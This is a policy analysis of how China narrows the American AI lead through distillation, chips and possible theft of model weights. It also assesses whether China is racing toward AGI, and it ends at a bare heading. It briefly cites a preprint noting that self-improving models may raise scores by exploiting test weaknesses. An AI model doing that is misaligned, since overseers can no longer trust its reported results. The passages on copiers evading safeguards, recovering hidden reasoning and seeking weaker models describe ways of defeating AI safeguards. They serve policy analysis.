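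The most cited estimate is IFP's. IFP expects compute to give the US a 13-month lead, but the measured gap is six and a half months, and IFP attributes the whole difference to distillation. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives the same figure for the measured gap.

The estimate is the difference between two uncertain numbers, so an error in either changes the estimate by the same amount. The table below uses the formula from the previous section, with a compute ratio of 16, to compare the measured gap with the corrected estimate of nine months.

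| Yearly growth in effective compute | Predicted lead | Unexplained if the true gap is 6.5 months | Unexplained if it is 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 14.4 | 7.9 | 5.4 |
| 15-fold | 12.3 | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| 30-fold | 9.8 | 3.3 | 0.8 |

IFP's conversion also depends on how much capability models gained from extra compute in the past. For much of that time, developers used little compute for reinforcement learning. If compute used for reinforcement learning adds more or less capability than compute used for pre-training, the 13-month figure will be wrong, and it is hard to know in which direction.

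The unexplained months also reflect ways of following a leader other than distillation. Chinese developers can read about methods that American companies have already proved, buy the same practice tasks for reinforcement learning, or steal secrets. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls all of these methods, including distillation, "drafting". ChinaTalk's estimate that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the United States covers all of them, so it is better read as an upper limit on the gap without distillation. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation, which would mean that distillation shortens the gap by somewhat less than three to six months.

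Measuring the effect of copying directly would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data. CNAS points out that no outsider has what is needed to do this, and that the runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing scores across subjects doesn't show how much copying helped either. Chinese models do relatively well on coding and science and worse on abstract puzzles, which could mean that their developers copied the skills that are easiest to copy, or that they concentrated on the skills customers pay for.

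America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that the steadiness of China's lag points to a regular cycle of copying and release. This is weak evidence, because the formula also gives a constant lag without any copying when the compute ratio and growth are constant. The lag has not been especially steady either. Epoch AI finds that it has ranged from four to 14 months.

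CNAS argues more convincingly that skilled companies in a fiercely competitive market wouldn't put so much effort into copying unless it was worthwhile. Their effort shows that distillation is worth its cost, but that cost is so low that a gain of a few weeks, rather than six months, could justify it.

Lambert thinks distillation is not a crucial factor. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, and he notes that training on another model's answers can unexpectedly make a model worse. His main argument is that in reinforcement learning, a model has to learn from its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the compute, and another model's answers can't replace them.

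The September figures weaken his argument about scale, because he was writing about 16 million exchanges and Anthropic has since reported almost twelve times as many. His point about reinforcement learning still holds for the attempts, but not for grading them, because Anthropic reports that both Zhipu and Xiaomi used Claude to judge answers. This could help in exactly the areas where a correct solution is hard to recognise.

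How much China gains from copying also depends on how easily its developers could replace what they copy. American companies pay human experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning, and China has plenty of experts who could do the same. DeepSeek also showed with an early version of R1 that reinforcement learning can produce reasoning without any copied examples, though less efficiently. CNAS replies that China's industry for expert data is underdeveloped, which suggests that its developers have been relying on American models instead. Both points can be right, in which case a sudden loss of access would hurt most in the first year and less as Chinese companies built up their own sources.

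Toner (2026), who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the Senate that several other factors matter at least as much as distillation. If the true gap is about nine months, 15-fold growth leaves roughly three or four months to explain, and distillation probably accounts for only part of them. A reasonable range for distillation's contribution is one to four months.

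The chip controls have probably added two to five months to the American lead, so copying may have cancelled much of their effect. The chip shortage also gives Chinese companies more reason to copy, though they would do so without the controls too. Lambert describes access to someone else's model as a shortcut to more compute, and it is much easier to arrange than smuggling tens of thousands of chips.

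Copying also makes Chinese progress depend on American progress. In ChinaTalk's example, if American developers held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might not shrink much. The more China relies on copying, the less of its lead the United States would lose by releasing models more slowly.

### Whether American developers can stop it

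One defence is to hide the model's reasoning. Claude now shows customers a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training than the full text. This has only partly worked, because Chinese developers found ways to recover the hidden reasoning. American companies have been closing a gap that came to light in August and allows this kind of recovery.

A second defence is to detect and block those who try to copy the models. Anthropic looks for accounts that seem to belong to a larger network, requires proof of identity from customers it suspects, and trains classifiers to recognise extraction attempts. It has also begun to charge for requests that Claude refuses, so failed attempts cost money too.

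Anthropic says its new measures have cut the amount of data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99 per cent, at a possible cost of 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue. A company would hardly give up that much money for show. But Anthropic can only count the copying it detects, and it warns that the effect may not last. Applied to the 190 million exchanges in the September report, a 90 per cent cut would leave 19 million, more than the total that alarmed Anthropic in February, while a 99 per cent cut would leave about 2 million. Anthropic found in its own experiments that distillation can bring large gains with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected, so even 2 million might be useful if the copiers chose their questions well.

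Hiding a model's reasoning doesn't hide its actions. A coding agent has to send its edits and commands to the customer's computer, which runs them and returns the results. The customer can record the whole sequence and keep only the cases in which the finished program passed its tests. A developer can train a model on those records without seeing the reasoning, though each record is less useful because it doesn't show which options the original model considered and rejected. Anthropic can't hide the code without making the product useless, and coding by agents was among the main targets of the campaigns it disclosed in February.

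Copiers can also turn to a less protected model. Zhipu gave up on copying hacking skills from Fable and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because it judged their safeguards weaker. Many requests arrive through cloud companies or resellers, so Anthropic may not see who sent them. Once one Chinese developer has copied a skill into a model and published the model's weights, others can learn from that model instead. Withholding a model from the general public seems to work better, since Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which it restricts in this way. But a developer that withholds its best models gives up most of the income from them.

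The US government has so far done little to stop the copying directly. In a memorandum of 23 April 2026, the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, and promised to help companies defend themselves and to hold the copiers accountable. The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify and punish the copiers. Existing export rules are poorly suited to stopping them. In June, CNAS noted that BIS doesn't count answers from a hosted model as a controlled item, so putting a Chinese company on the Entity List might not stop American companies from serving it. CNAS also found that uncertainty about antitrust and privacy law discourages American developers from sharing warning signs with each other.

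tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, single out distillation among the ways in which China benefits from American AI because it may matter a great deal and looks comparatively fixable. Lambert disagrees about the fix. He expects it to be far harder to stop people from copying text than to restrict shipments of chips. The evidence so far suggests that American companies can make copying slower and more expensive, but only if they all do it.

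### The test that runs until mid-2027

The new defences are a rough test of how much copying matters. If they hold and Chinese models fall further behind by mid-2027, that would suggest copying mattered. If they hold but the gap stays the same, the sceptics were probably right.

The effect will take time to appear, because Chinese developers still have the data they collected earlier, and it will be gradual. If Chinese models improved from January 2027 two-thirds as fast as American models did at the same level of capability, the gap would grow from seven months to nine by the end of June. Nine months is well within the gap's past range. The best time to measure the gap is just after a major Chinese release.

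The November rule on remote access began to have an effect at almost the same time as the defences. By the formula, losing all rented chips would add a little over a month to the gap, and the disruption of moving to other data centres could add more. The rule and the defences can both affect the same model. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that, according to the White House, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned chips in Thailand and on data illicitly taken from American developers. If its successor disappoints, that alone won't show whether the loss of chips or the loss of data was responsible.

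DeepSeek is a better test case because it copied heavily in July but relies less on foreign data centres than Moonshot or Alibaba, so the rule should affect it less. Tom's Hardware relays a report that DeepSeek is already struggling with the new barriers to copying, but its move to Huawei chips could also cause delays. ByteDance is a second comparison because it renounced distillation months before the rule. Zhang admitted that this was causing the company to fall behind. That is modest evidence that copying helps, though a founder might also prefer to explain weak models as the result of a principled choice.

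Comparing skills could also help distinguish a loss of copied data from a loss of chips. Losing the data should show up most in reasoning and coding by agents, the skills that the copiers targeted, while losing chips should slow new flagship models in all skills.

If the gap is ten months or more after major Chinese releases in mid-2027, that would favour the claim that distillation has gained China at least three months by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5 to 1, because the chip rule could also have caused the gap. The ratio would rise to 3 to 1 if DeepSeek had fallen back as far as Moonshot and Alibaba, mostly in reasoning and coding.

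If the gap didn't widen at all, that would be more informative, at perhaps 1 to 4, because the chip rule and the defences should both widen it. This holds only if American developers haven't slowed down and the defences have worked. Anthropic's figures are a poor guide to whether the defences have worked, since they leave out any copying Anthropic fails to detect. Prices on the Chinese grey market would be a useful check. CNAS found that the largest reseller of Claude access on Chinese shopping sites had completed more than 50,000 sales. If access is still cheap and plentiful there in mid-2027, an unchanged gap would be almost no evidence of how much China gains from copying.

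## Allowing for the theft of model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights has the whole model at once, so a single theft could cut the American lead to zero in a day. Distillation can't do this, because collecting another model's answers and training on them takes time and transfers only part of that model's ability.

### What thieves gain from weights, secrets and chips

The weights of a leading model probably fill several terabytes, so copying them is difficult but possible, as Toner told the Senate. A thief saves the cost of training and the months of research behind it. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* by the American research organisation RAND (2024), the thief then needs only chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the design that determines how the weights fit together. The thief might work out the architecture from the weights themselves.

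Running one copy of a stolen model takes few chips. A three-terabyte model would fit in the memory of about 40 H100s, and China has millions of H100-equivalents. Chip controls therefore offer little protection against the use of a stolen model for hacking or weapons research, where a few copies may be enough. The thief can also remove the model's safeguards, and the developer can't see what the stolen copy is used for. Both problems already exist with open-weight models, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains.

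Stolen weights also make distillation more effective. *DeepSeek, Distillation, and AI IP Theft*, by the Washington advocacy group ARI, explains that a developer with full access to a model can train its own model to match the original's internal workings as well as its answers. The developer also wouldn't face account bans or hidden reasoning.

Research secrets are the methods behind a model, such as a training recipe or the knowledge that a certain idea failed. Toner notes that a secret may be only a sentence long, and that researchers often take secrets with them when they move between companies. Stolen weights give the thief one model, which becomes outdated, while a good method improves every model the thief trains afterwards. If each year algorithms become three times as efficient and effective compute grows 15-fold, a developer a year behind on methods would gain about five months by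 learning all the methods it lacked. Thieves also target training data. In spring 2026, hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies data to leading American developers.

Compute is much harder to steal, because a thief can't copy a chip the way they can copy a file. A thief can steal chip designs, but Toner thinks they are of limited use without access to factories like TSMC's. A country that stole both weights and secrets would therefore still be short of chips.

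### RAND's five levels and where developers stand

Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels, each based on the attackers that a developer at that level could probably stop. Their study describes 38 distinct kinds of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study.

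| Level | Attackers the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state cyber agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

SL4 and SL5 matter most for a chip-based lead over China, because the weights of a leading model would be an obvious target for a state.

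Anthropic publishes more about its aims than most developers. It designed its current standard, ASL-3, to protect weights from non-state attackers, according to the policy text in ETO AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to maintain or improve those protections. It also recommends roughly SL4 for the whole industry once AI can replace a company's researchers or roughly double the pace of AI progress, but says it can't commit to following that recommendation on its own.

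That threshold may be close. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #193* that Anthropic told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatic acceleration, and METR's estimate of a doubling also suggests the threshold is near. Anthropic could soon have models for which it recommends protection against states while promising protection only against lesser attackers.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the February post announcing the new policy, gives a reason for this. It cites RAND's finding that robust protection against states is "currently not possible" and will require help from the national security community. RAND wrote that in 2024, but some of the obstacles take years to remove. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a draft set of requirements for AI data centres, aims for protection at the highest level by 2028 or 2029. It begins with buildings, hardware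 and staff because these need the longest preparation.

Better AI also helps attackers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's reading of the company's latest risk assessment, reports that the hacking ability of AI models was the largest cause of changes to that assessment, including changes to the appendix on protecting weights.

The evidence about OpenAI comes mostly from former employees and outside testers. In a November 2026 Reuters investigation, carried by the Indian Express as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, five people described controls so lax that foreign governments could obtain sensitive technical information fairly easily. The security firm Hacktron AI said its researchers used an Anthropic model in July to get into some of OpenAI's internal systems, including its main code repository. OpenAI replied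 that it keeps the weights elsewhere and stores its most sensitive work under strict access controls. According to one of Reuters' sources, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security in August.

This evidence suggests that research secrets are easier to steal than weights. It doesn't show that outsiders could have reached OpenAI's weights, but it also gives no reason to think that OpenAI could stop a determined state. A fair guess is that the best-protected companies are at about SL3 for their weights, though this is based on stated aims and scattered incidents because developers don't publish independent tests of their security.

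A thief also needs to succeed only once. If four companies had models good enough that stealing any one of them would erase the lead, and each company had a 10 per cent chance of losing its weights in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 34 per cent, assuming the risks were independent. They probably aren't, since one new hacking technique could work against all four, but good security at a single company isn't enough.

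### Known thefts and leaks

No government or company has publicly confirmed that China, or any other state, stole the weights of a leading American model. But weights have leaked in other ways. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing press reports about Meta in March 2023 and the French developer Mistral in January 2024.

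On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) released a joint report on Chinese AI models. One of its five headline findings is that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, but none of the five mentions stolen weights. The omission is only weak evidence that no theft has happened, because a theft would probably appear in the report's classified annex.

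The best-documented theft of AI secrets was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China that proposed to build such systems. The files would have helped a Chinese company get more out of its chips, but they didn't include a finished model.

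In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions, ruling that the prosecution had not proved he knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government, but the trade secret convictions stand. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison and called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort", as Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports. Accounts of the case from before August, including Toner's testimony, therefore overstate what the courts have established about China's role.

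The same judge had described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That is worrying, because prosecutors didn't charge Ding until March 2024, almost two years after the first upload. A trained agent with a government's support would probably be harder to catch, though Google may have improved its defences since.

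Other incidents also involved secrets rather than weights. An outsider got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and took details about GPT-4. In October 2026 American prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer from Saudi Arabia with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The same month the security start-up Cathedral Systems said it had gained access to Anthropic Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic gave a narrower account, saying the data included some business contacts and basic account records.

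### What a theft would do to a chip-based lead

People draw opposite conclusions from the risk of theft. Some argue that if China can steal the best American model at any time, chips don't give the US a real lead, and an American company that slows down for safety will be overtaken. Others argue that chip controls matter most after a theft, because both sides then have the same model and the main advantage left is having more chips. A thief with fewer chips can run fewer copies of the model and do less research with them.

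Both arguments depend on how fast the thief improves the stolen model. Suppose the thief is seven months behind the owner and the theft closes that gap. If the thief then progresses at half the owner's speed, after six months it will have made three months' worth of the owner's progress and will be three months behind.

| Thief's speed compared with the owner's | Gap after 6 months | Gap after 12 months | Time until the gap is 7 months again |
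|---|---|---|---|
| No progress | 6 | 12 | 7 months |
| A quarter | 4.5 | 9 | 9 months |
| Half | 3 | 6 | 14 months |
| Three quarters | 1.5 | 3 | 28 months |
| The same | 0 | 0 | Never |

The theft is a serious but temporary setback if the thief progresses at a quarter of the owner's speed. If the thief progresses just as fast as the owner, the owner never regains its lead, and the view that chip-based leads are illusory is correct.

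Chinese developers have stayed roughly seven months behind American ones for three years, so they have improved about as fast with far fewer chips. That seems to suggest a speed near the bottom of the table, but a follower can copy the leader's answers and methods, and a thief that has just drawn level has much less to copy. It would probably progress slowly at first and speed up as the owner moved ahead. It would slow down less if it had also stolen research secrets, or kept stealing them.

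If AI systems do most of the research, a thief with a sixteenth of the owner's compute also has about a sixteenth as many researchers. Its research slows by less than a factor of 16, because many researchers working at once duplicate each other's work. If 16 times as much compute doubles the speed of research, the thief progresses at half the owner's speed. Without the controls, lower Chinese spending alone might still put the thief at a 7.5-fold disadvantage in compute, and by the same rule it would progress at 60 per cent of the owner's speed. After a year, the thief would be 6 months behind with the controls and 4.8 months behind without them.

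On these assumptions, the controls add a little over a month to the gap in the first year after a theft. If compute matters more, so that a 16-fold advantage makes research four times as fast, they add about 1.4 months. Much of the American advantage in chips comes from higher spending rather than the controls, so the claim that the controls themselves matter most after a theft is too strong.

The effect looks larger in the forward-looking gap, which is the time the thief would still need to reach the owner's present model. After a year at half the owner's speed, the thief would need another 12 months with the controls in place, compared with about eight if it could work at 60 per cent without them. The controls therefore add about four months by this measure, which matters most for safety.

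A pause is still dangerous just after a theft, because an owner that stops completely falls behind immediately. If the owner only halves its speed, it stays level with a thief that develops at half the owner's original speed. A chip advantage that survives a theft can therefore let the owner slow development well before it can let it stop completely.

### Does security slow a developer down?

Many security measures slow down work. Will DePue, the former OpenAI researcher behind the Blackwell study, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so intense. Researchers are used to discussing ideas freely across a company, and strict secrecy would stop much of that.

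Protecting weights should slow research less than protecting secret research methods. Few people need to read the full weights, so a developer can keep them in a few secure places and let staff use the model through interfaces that make copying difficult. The files are also very large, which gives the developer a better chance of noticing or blocking an attempt to move them. These measures don't work for ideas, which people can pass on in conversation. A second RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), sets out five matching levels of protection for research methods. The top two could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting of staff, and limits on remote work, travel and communication.

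If strict security measures slow a developer by 10 per cent, it loses 1.2 months of progress in a year. A theft takes away seven months of its lead at once. By this rough calculation, the measures save more of the lead than they lose if they cut the yearly chance of theft by more than about 17 percentage points. The cut must be larger if the lead matters only much later, because the developer would have regained part of the lost lead by then. It can be smaller if the developer needs the lead immediately, for example to start a safety slowdown.

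The 10 per cent figure is only an assumption. A company may also weigh the trade-off differently from the country, because a developer that slows down for security falls behind its American rivals straight away, while a theft from any one of them shortens the US lead over China for them all. Government help would spread the burden more fairly. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, IFP, 2026) recommends that defence and intelligence agencies agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility.

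### Would a longer lead invite more theft?

A longer lead makes a successful theft more valuable. If the lead grows from seven months to 18, stolen weights save China 18 months instead of seven. The other ways of catching up are also getting harder, and if Chinese companies can't rent enough chips or collect enough answers from American models, stealing the weights becomes more attractive. A slowdown would make it more attractive still, because a stolen model stays among the best for longer when its owner has stopped making better ones.

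However, a chip shortage also limits what a thief can do with stolen weights. China may already be trying as hard as it can to steal them, and if it is failing for lack of ability, more motivation would change little. Nobody has good evidence on how much effort China puts into stealing weights, so it is reasonable to assume that an 18-month lead would attract somewhat more attempts than a seven-month lead, but not to treat this as an argument against having a lead.

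Anthropic's policy also supplies an argument for cooperation. It bases the level of security an industry needs on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime, and developers inside the regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. On that reasoning, a working agreement with China would reduce the need for SL5, but only if each side trusted the other to have stopped stealing weights.

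### Thefts that nobody sees

A developer may not notice that its model weights have been stolen, because copying a file leaves the original in place. A state that stole a model would have good reason to keep quiet, use it internally, and avoid releasing anything that looked too similar. The known cases are therefore mostly attempts that failed or thefts that were carried out carelessly. Developers can also miss their own weaknesses for a long time. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed a gap it had overlooked for eleven months in its classifiers, the programs that screen how people use its models.

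The lack of a confirmed theft should therefore only slightly lower a reader's estimate of the chance that one has happened. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that China already holds the stolen weights of a leading American model, and a 25 per cent chance that such a theft would have become public by now. The lack of public confirmation then lowers the first estimate to about 24 per cent.

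The behaviour of Chinese companies is better evidence. According to Anthropic, Alibaba and Moonshot were still collecting millions of Claude's answers every week between May and July 2026. A company that had Claude's weights could have produced those answers on its own chips, without fake accounts or the risk of a ban. So these companies probably did not have the weights of the models they were copying. A government agency could still have had the weights and chosen not to share them.

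An undetected theft would do the most damage during a slowdown. Suppose an American company believes it has a seven-month lead and stops for six months to do safety work. If China had stolen the company's best model the day before without being detected, and then progressed at half the company's usual speed, China would be three months ahead when the company started again. A cautious planner would therefore treat the measured lead as an upper limit and prefer a slower pace to a full stop until the weights are better protected.

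### What should move the estimate

The ratios here apply to the claim that China will hold stolen weights of a leading American model by the end of 2027.

Short of a confession, the strongest evidence of theft would come from a published model. DePue's group showed that some of the random numbers a model starts with survive training. American developers could look for their own starting numbers in Chinese open-weight models, and a clear match would be close to proof of theft. Finding no match would be only weak evidence against theft, because a thief could train a new model, with new starting numbers, on the stolen model's outputs.

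If a Chinese model equalled an American one on private tests before anyone outside the American company had used the American model, that would favour the claim by perhaps 3 to 1, because distillation couldn't explain the result, though independent progress could. If Chinese companies stopped buying access to American models while it was still cheap and easy to get, that would favour the claim by perhaps 2 to 1.

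Independent security tests would be the best evidence in the other direction. If government experts tried to steal the weights of every leading American developer and failed, a ratio of 1 to 3 would be reasonable. The same result at only one company should count for much less, since a thief would target another company. A company's own announcement that it has reached SL4 should count for very little.

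News of another arrest or another break-in to a company's messages should only slightly raise the estimated odds of weight theft, perhaps by a factor of 1.2. It should raise the odds for theft of research secrets more.

Open-weight models offer a way to measure how fast a thief could improve a stolen model, because anyone can legally use the weights as soon as they are published. When Moonshot publishes a model, other Chinese developers with fewer chips can build on it. If they improve it as fast as Moonshot does, a thief with few chips could probably keep up with the model's owner, and the case for relying on a lead in chips after a theft would be weak. If they fall well behind within a year, chip controls would still be useful after a theft.

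## Judging whether China is racing toward AGI

How hard China will push with scarce chips, copied answers or stolen weights depends on what it is trying to build. Heavy investment in AI doesn't by itself show that a country is racing to reach AGI before a rival. "China" also covers several groups with different aims, and any one of them could be racing while the others are not. Top leaders can order a crash programme, ministries write plans and rules, companies decide what to train, and researchers choose their own problems within limits.

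| Actor | Words that would suggest racing | Use of money and chips | Acceptance of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top leadership | AGI as a national goal with a date | A crash programme for AGI | Orders to press on despite known dangers |
| Ministries | AGI targets in plans | Chips reserved for the strongest developers | Safety rules waived for them |
| Companies | AGI as the main aim | Products go short of chips so that bigger models can train | Releases without serious testing |
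| Researchers | Promises of AGI soon | Grants concentrated on AGI | Self-improving systems without human checks |

Chinese statements about AGI are the easiest evidence to find, and most of the public debate relies on them. But they also take the least effort to produce, and they are hard to translate.

### One Chinese term with two meanings

Chinese writers use the same term, 通用人工智能, for AGI and for general-purpose AI, which can do many jobs instead of one. According to Zilan Qian's 2026 ChinaTalk essay, *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, the government used the term in its 2017 AI plan, at a time when readers could safely take it to mean general-purpose AI.

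The term returned in March 2026 in the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets out policy up to 2030. In Qian's translation, China will "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". She thinks the older reading no longer works, because the plan's next sentence deals separately with general-purpose large models. Her argument is good but not conclusive, since the same adjective, 通用, appears in both Chinese terms.

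Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls the plan's mention of AGI the first explicit reference to it in a major Chinese national policy document. Trivium, an advisory firm, also sees caution in the verb "explore". Beijing may doubt that ever larger models are the only route to AGI, or may not want to tie national strategy to a contested idea. A participant in the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* said the 140-page document spends less than half a sentence on AGI.

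The plan's language on chips is much stronger. It calls for "extraordinary measures" to achieve technological self-reliance, especially in semiconductors. Officials who wanted AGI as urgently as they want chips would probably have used similar language for both. The AGI wording is still slightly more likely if the leadership is racing than if it only wants to keep up with an important field, so a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 seems fair.

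### What Beijing pays for

The best-known case that China is not racing comes from Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution. He told Congress that Chinese policymakers aren't aiming for AGI and want to use AI as a general-purpose technology to improve many industries. Their main programme, AI Plus, promotes AI in manufacturing, health care, scientific research, education and government services. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, he argues that Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, from September 2025, drew the same contrast between China's long-term development goals and Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

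The new Five-Year Plan did little to change this. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, an analysis by the newsletter AI Safety in China, finds that the plan mostly reinforces AI Plus and often repeats the previous August's policy almost word for word.

Spending also suggests that China is not racing toward AGI. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. But low spending is weaker evidence than it looks, because Chinese companies have less capital and can't buy all the chips they want. They could be racing as hard as they can and still spend less than American companies that aren't racing.

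Beijing's use of the resources it controls is a more useful guide. China has a crash programme to make chips, which Chan compares to the Manhattan Project, but as of late 2025 there was no sign of a similar state effort to pool resources for AGI. Beijing has also made robots and other AI-controlled machines a key target of a $138 billion national venture fund.

Beijing's response to Nvidia's H200 is the most informative evidence. After Washington allowed sales of the chip, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chipmakers. Leaders who believed AGI was two or three years away and would decide the balance of power would want every good chip they could get. Putting the domestic industry first might make sense if they expected AGI in the late 2030s. But even a racing government might refuse the H200 in the hope of a better offer. The import limits are evidence against racing, with a likelihood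 ratio of perhaps 1 to 2.

The emphasis on industry is harder to interpret, because some Chinese researchers regard it as a route to AGI. *Wuhan's AI Development*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that exposing AI to real-world problems across a whole city supports China's progress toward general AI. If so, putting robots in factories could be part of an AGI programme as well as a way to raise output.

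### The Chinese companies and scientists who want AGI

Brookings names Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Eddie Wu of Alibaba as exceptions to Chinese companies' general lack of interest in AGI. Qian finds more, including the heads of Zhipu and MiniMax. Liang said in 2025 that DeepSeek was betting on three routes to AGI: mathematics and coding, natural language, and models that handle several kinds of input, such as text and images. Some of this talk is salesmanship. Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, described his route to AGI just before the company went public.

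Most American developers say they hope to automate coding and research first, so that AI can build better AI. Zhang instead wants a model that can predict how the physical world will respond to an action. A robot then acts, and the model learns from the difference between the prediction and the result. Wu justifies this longer route by saying that written data, in any quantity, contains only what people have already expressed.

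This approach is slower, since robots can't gather experience as fast as software can run. It also depends less on chips and more on factories, which China has plenty of. If Zhang and Wu are right about how to reach AGI, the chip controls will slow China less than the compute ratio suggests. If the American developers are right, China's most ambitious companies are putting some of their effort into the slower route.

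These ideas have reached the top leadership. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo on AI at a session Xi Jinping chaired. According to Qian, Zheng expects AGI to cope with physical surroundings and people as well as process data. Qian also notes that the Five-Year Plan's list of promising technologies resembles what leading scientists had been recommending. But a briefing shows only that leaders have heard of an idea, and Qian herself concludes that Beijing is "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled".

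Chinese developers are using AI to help build its successors, which Americans would call recursive self-improvement. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute claimed in September 2025 that its system had discovered over 100 new neural network designs in two days. MiniMax claimed in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. Neither used the Chinese term for recursive self-improvement. As Qian points out, a company can want to automate its coding whatever it thinks about AGI, because coding tools save money and sell well. People who search Chinese documents for "AGI" or "self-improvement" may therefore miss the most important work.

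Published results on full self-improvement are modest. UA.News' *Chinese researchers propose five levels of AI self-improvement* describes a Chinese preprint from September 2026 that ranks systems by how much of their own development they can direct. One existing system slightly improved a mid-sized model's test scores over four rounds of experiments. According to the preprint, such systems still need a lot of computing power and human oversight, and a model may raise its scores by exploiting weaknesses in the tests.

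Investors are giving the more ambitious companies a lot of money. In October DeepSeek was close to raising $12 billion, according to a Bloomberg report cited by NDTV Profit. That is about two-thirds of what Alibaba plans to invest in AI in a year. DeepSeek's founder says he wants AGI, and the company may soon have far more than a start-up's budget to pursue it, whether or not Beijing shares his aim.

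### China's answer to the calls for a slowdown

In an essay on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development of the most capable AI, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI supported him. In the same essay, he asked Washington to keep restricting chip sales to China.

The first Chinese reactions were hostile. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Global Times, a state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. The Business Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* reports that China Daily, also state-owned, called the push "self-serving" and compared the American companies to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest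 list. The China Daily editorial also said China and the United States should cooperate where neither could manage the consequences alone.

Guo was milder a day later. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that he called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control" and said no single country or company can find solutions alone. He wanted the United Nations to play the main role.

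Chinese companies carried on as before, releasing 16 models in a single month, according to a Nikkei Asia report relayed by NDTV Profit. A DeepSeek engineer told Nikkei that he rejected the slowdown because he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable. These releases are poor evidence of a decision to race, because developers must have started work on most of the models before Amodei wrote his essay.

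Many Chinese models are also open-weight, which is hard to reconcile with a national race. A state determined to reach AGI before the United States would be unlikely to let its best developers publish weights that American companies can download. Private companies have commercial reasons to publish weights, since free models attract customers who may later pay for services.

Senior Chinese scientists gave fuller reasons at a forum in Hong Kong, according to an early December article in India's Free Press Journal that drew on a South China Morning Post report. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national AI advisory committee, said, "Development is paramount." He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads an AI strategy institute, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace instead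 of powerful people with vested interests. He pointed to civil aviation, where strict safety rules haven't stopped innovation, and urged mandatory reporting of accidents.

Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the session, said that companies building leading models may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it. An approach like Gao's, which applies a rule only to systems that exceed their design limits, could then take effect too late.

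### Chinese officials on losing control of AI

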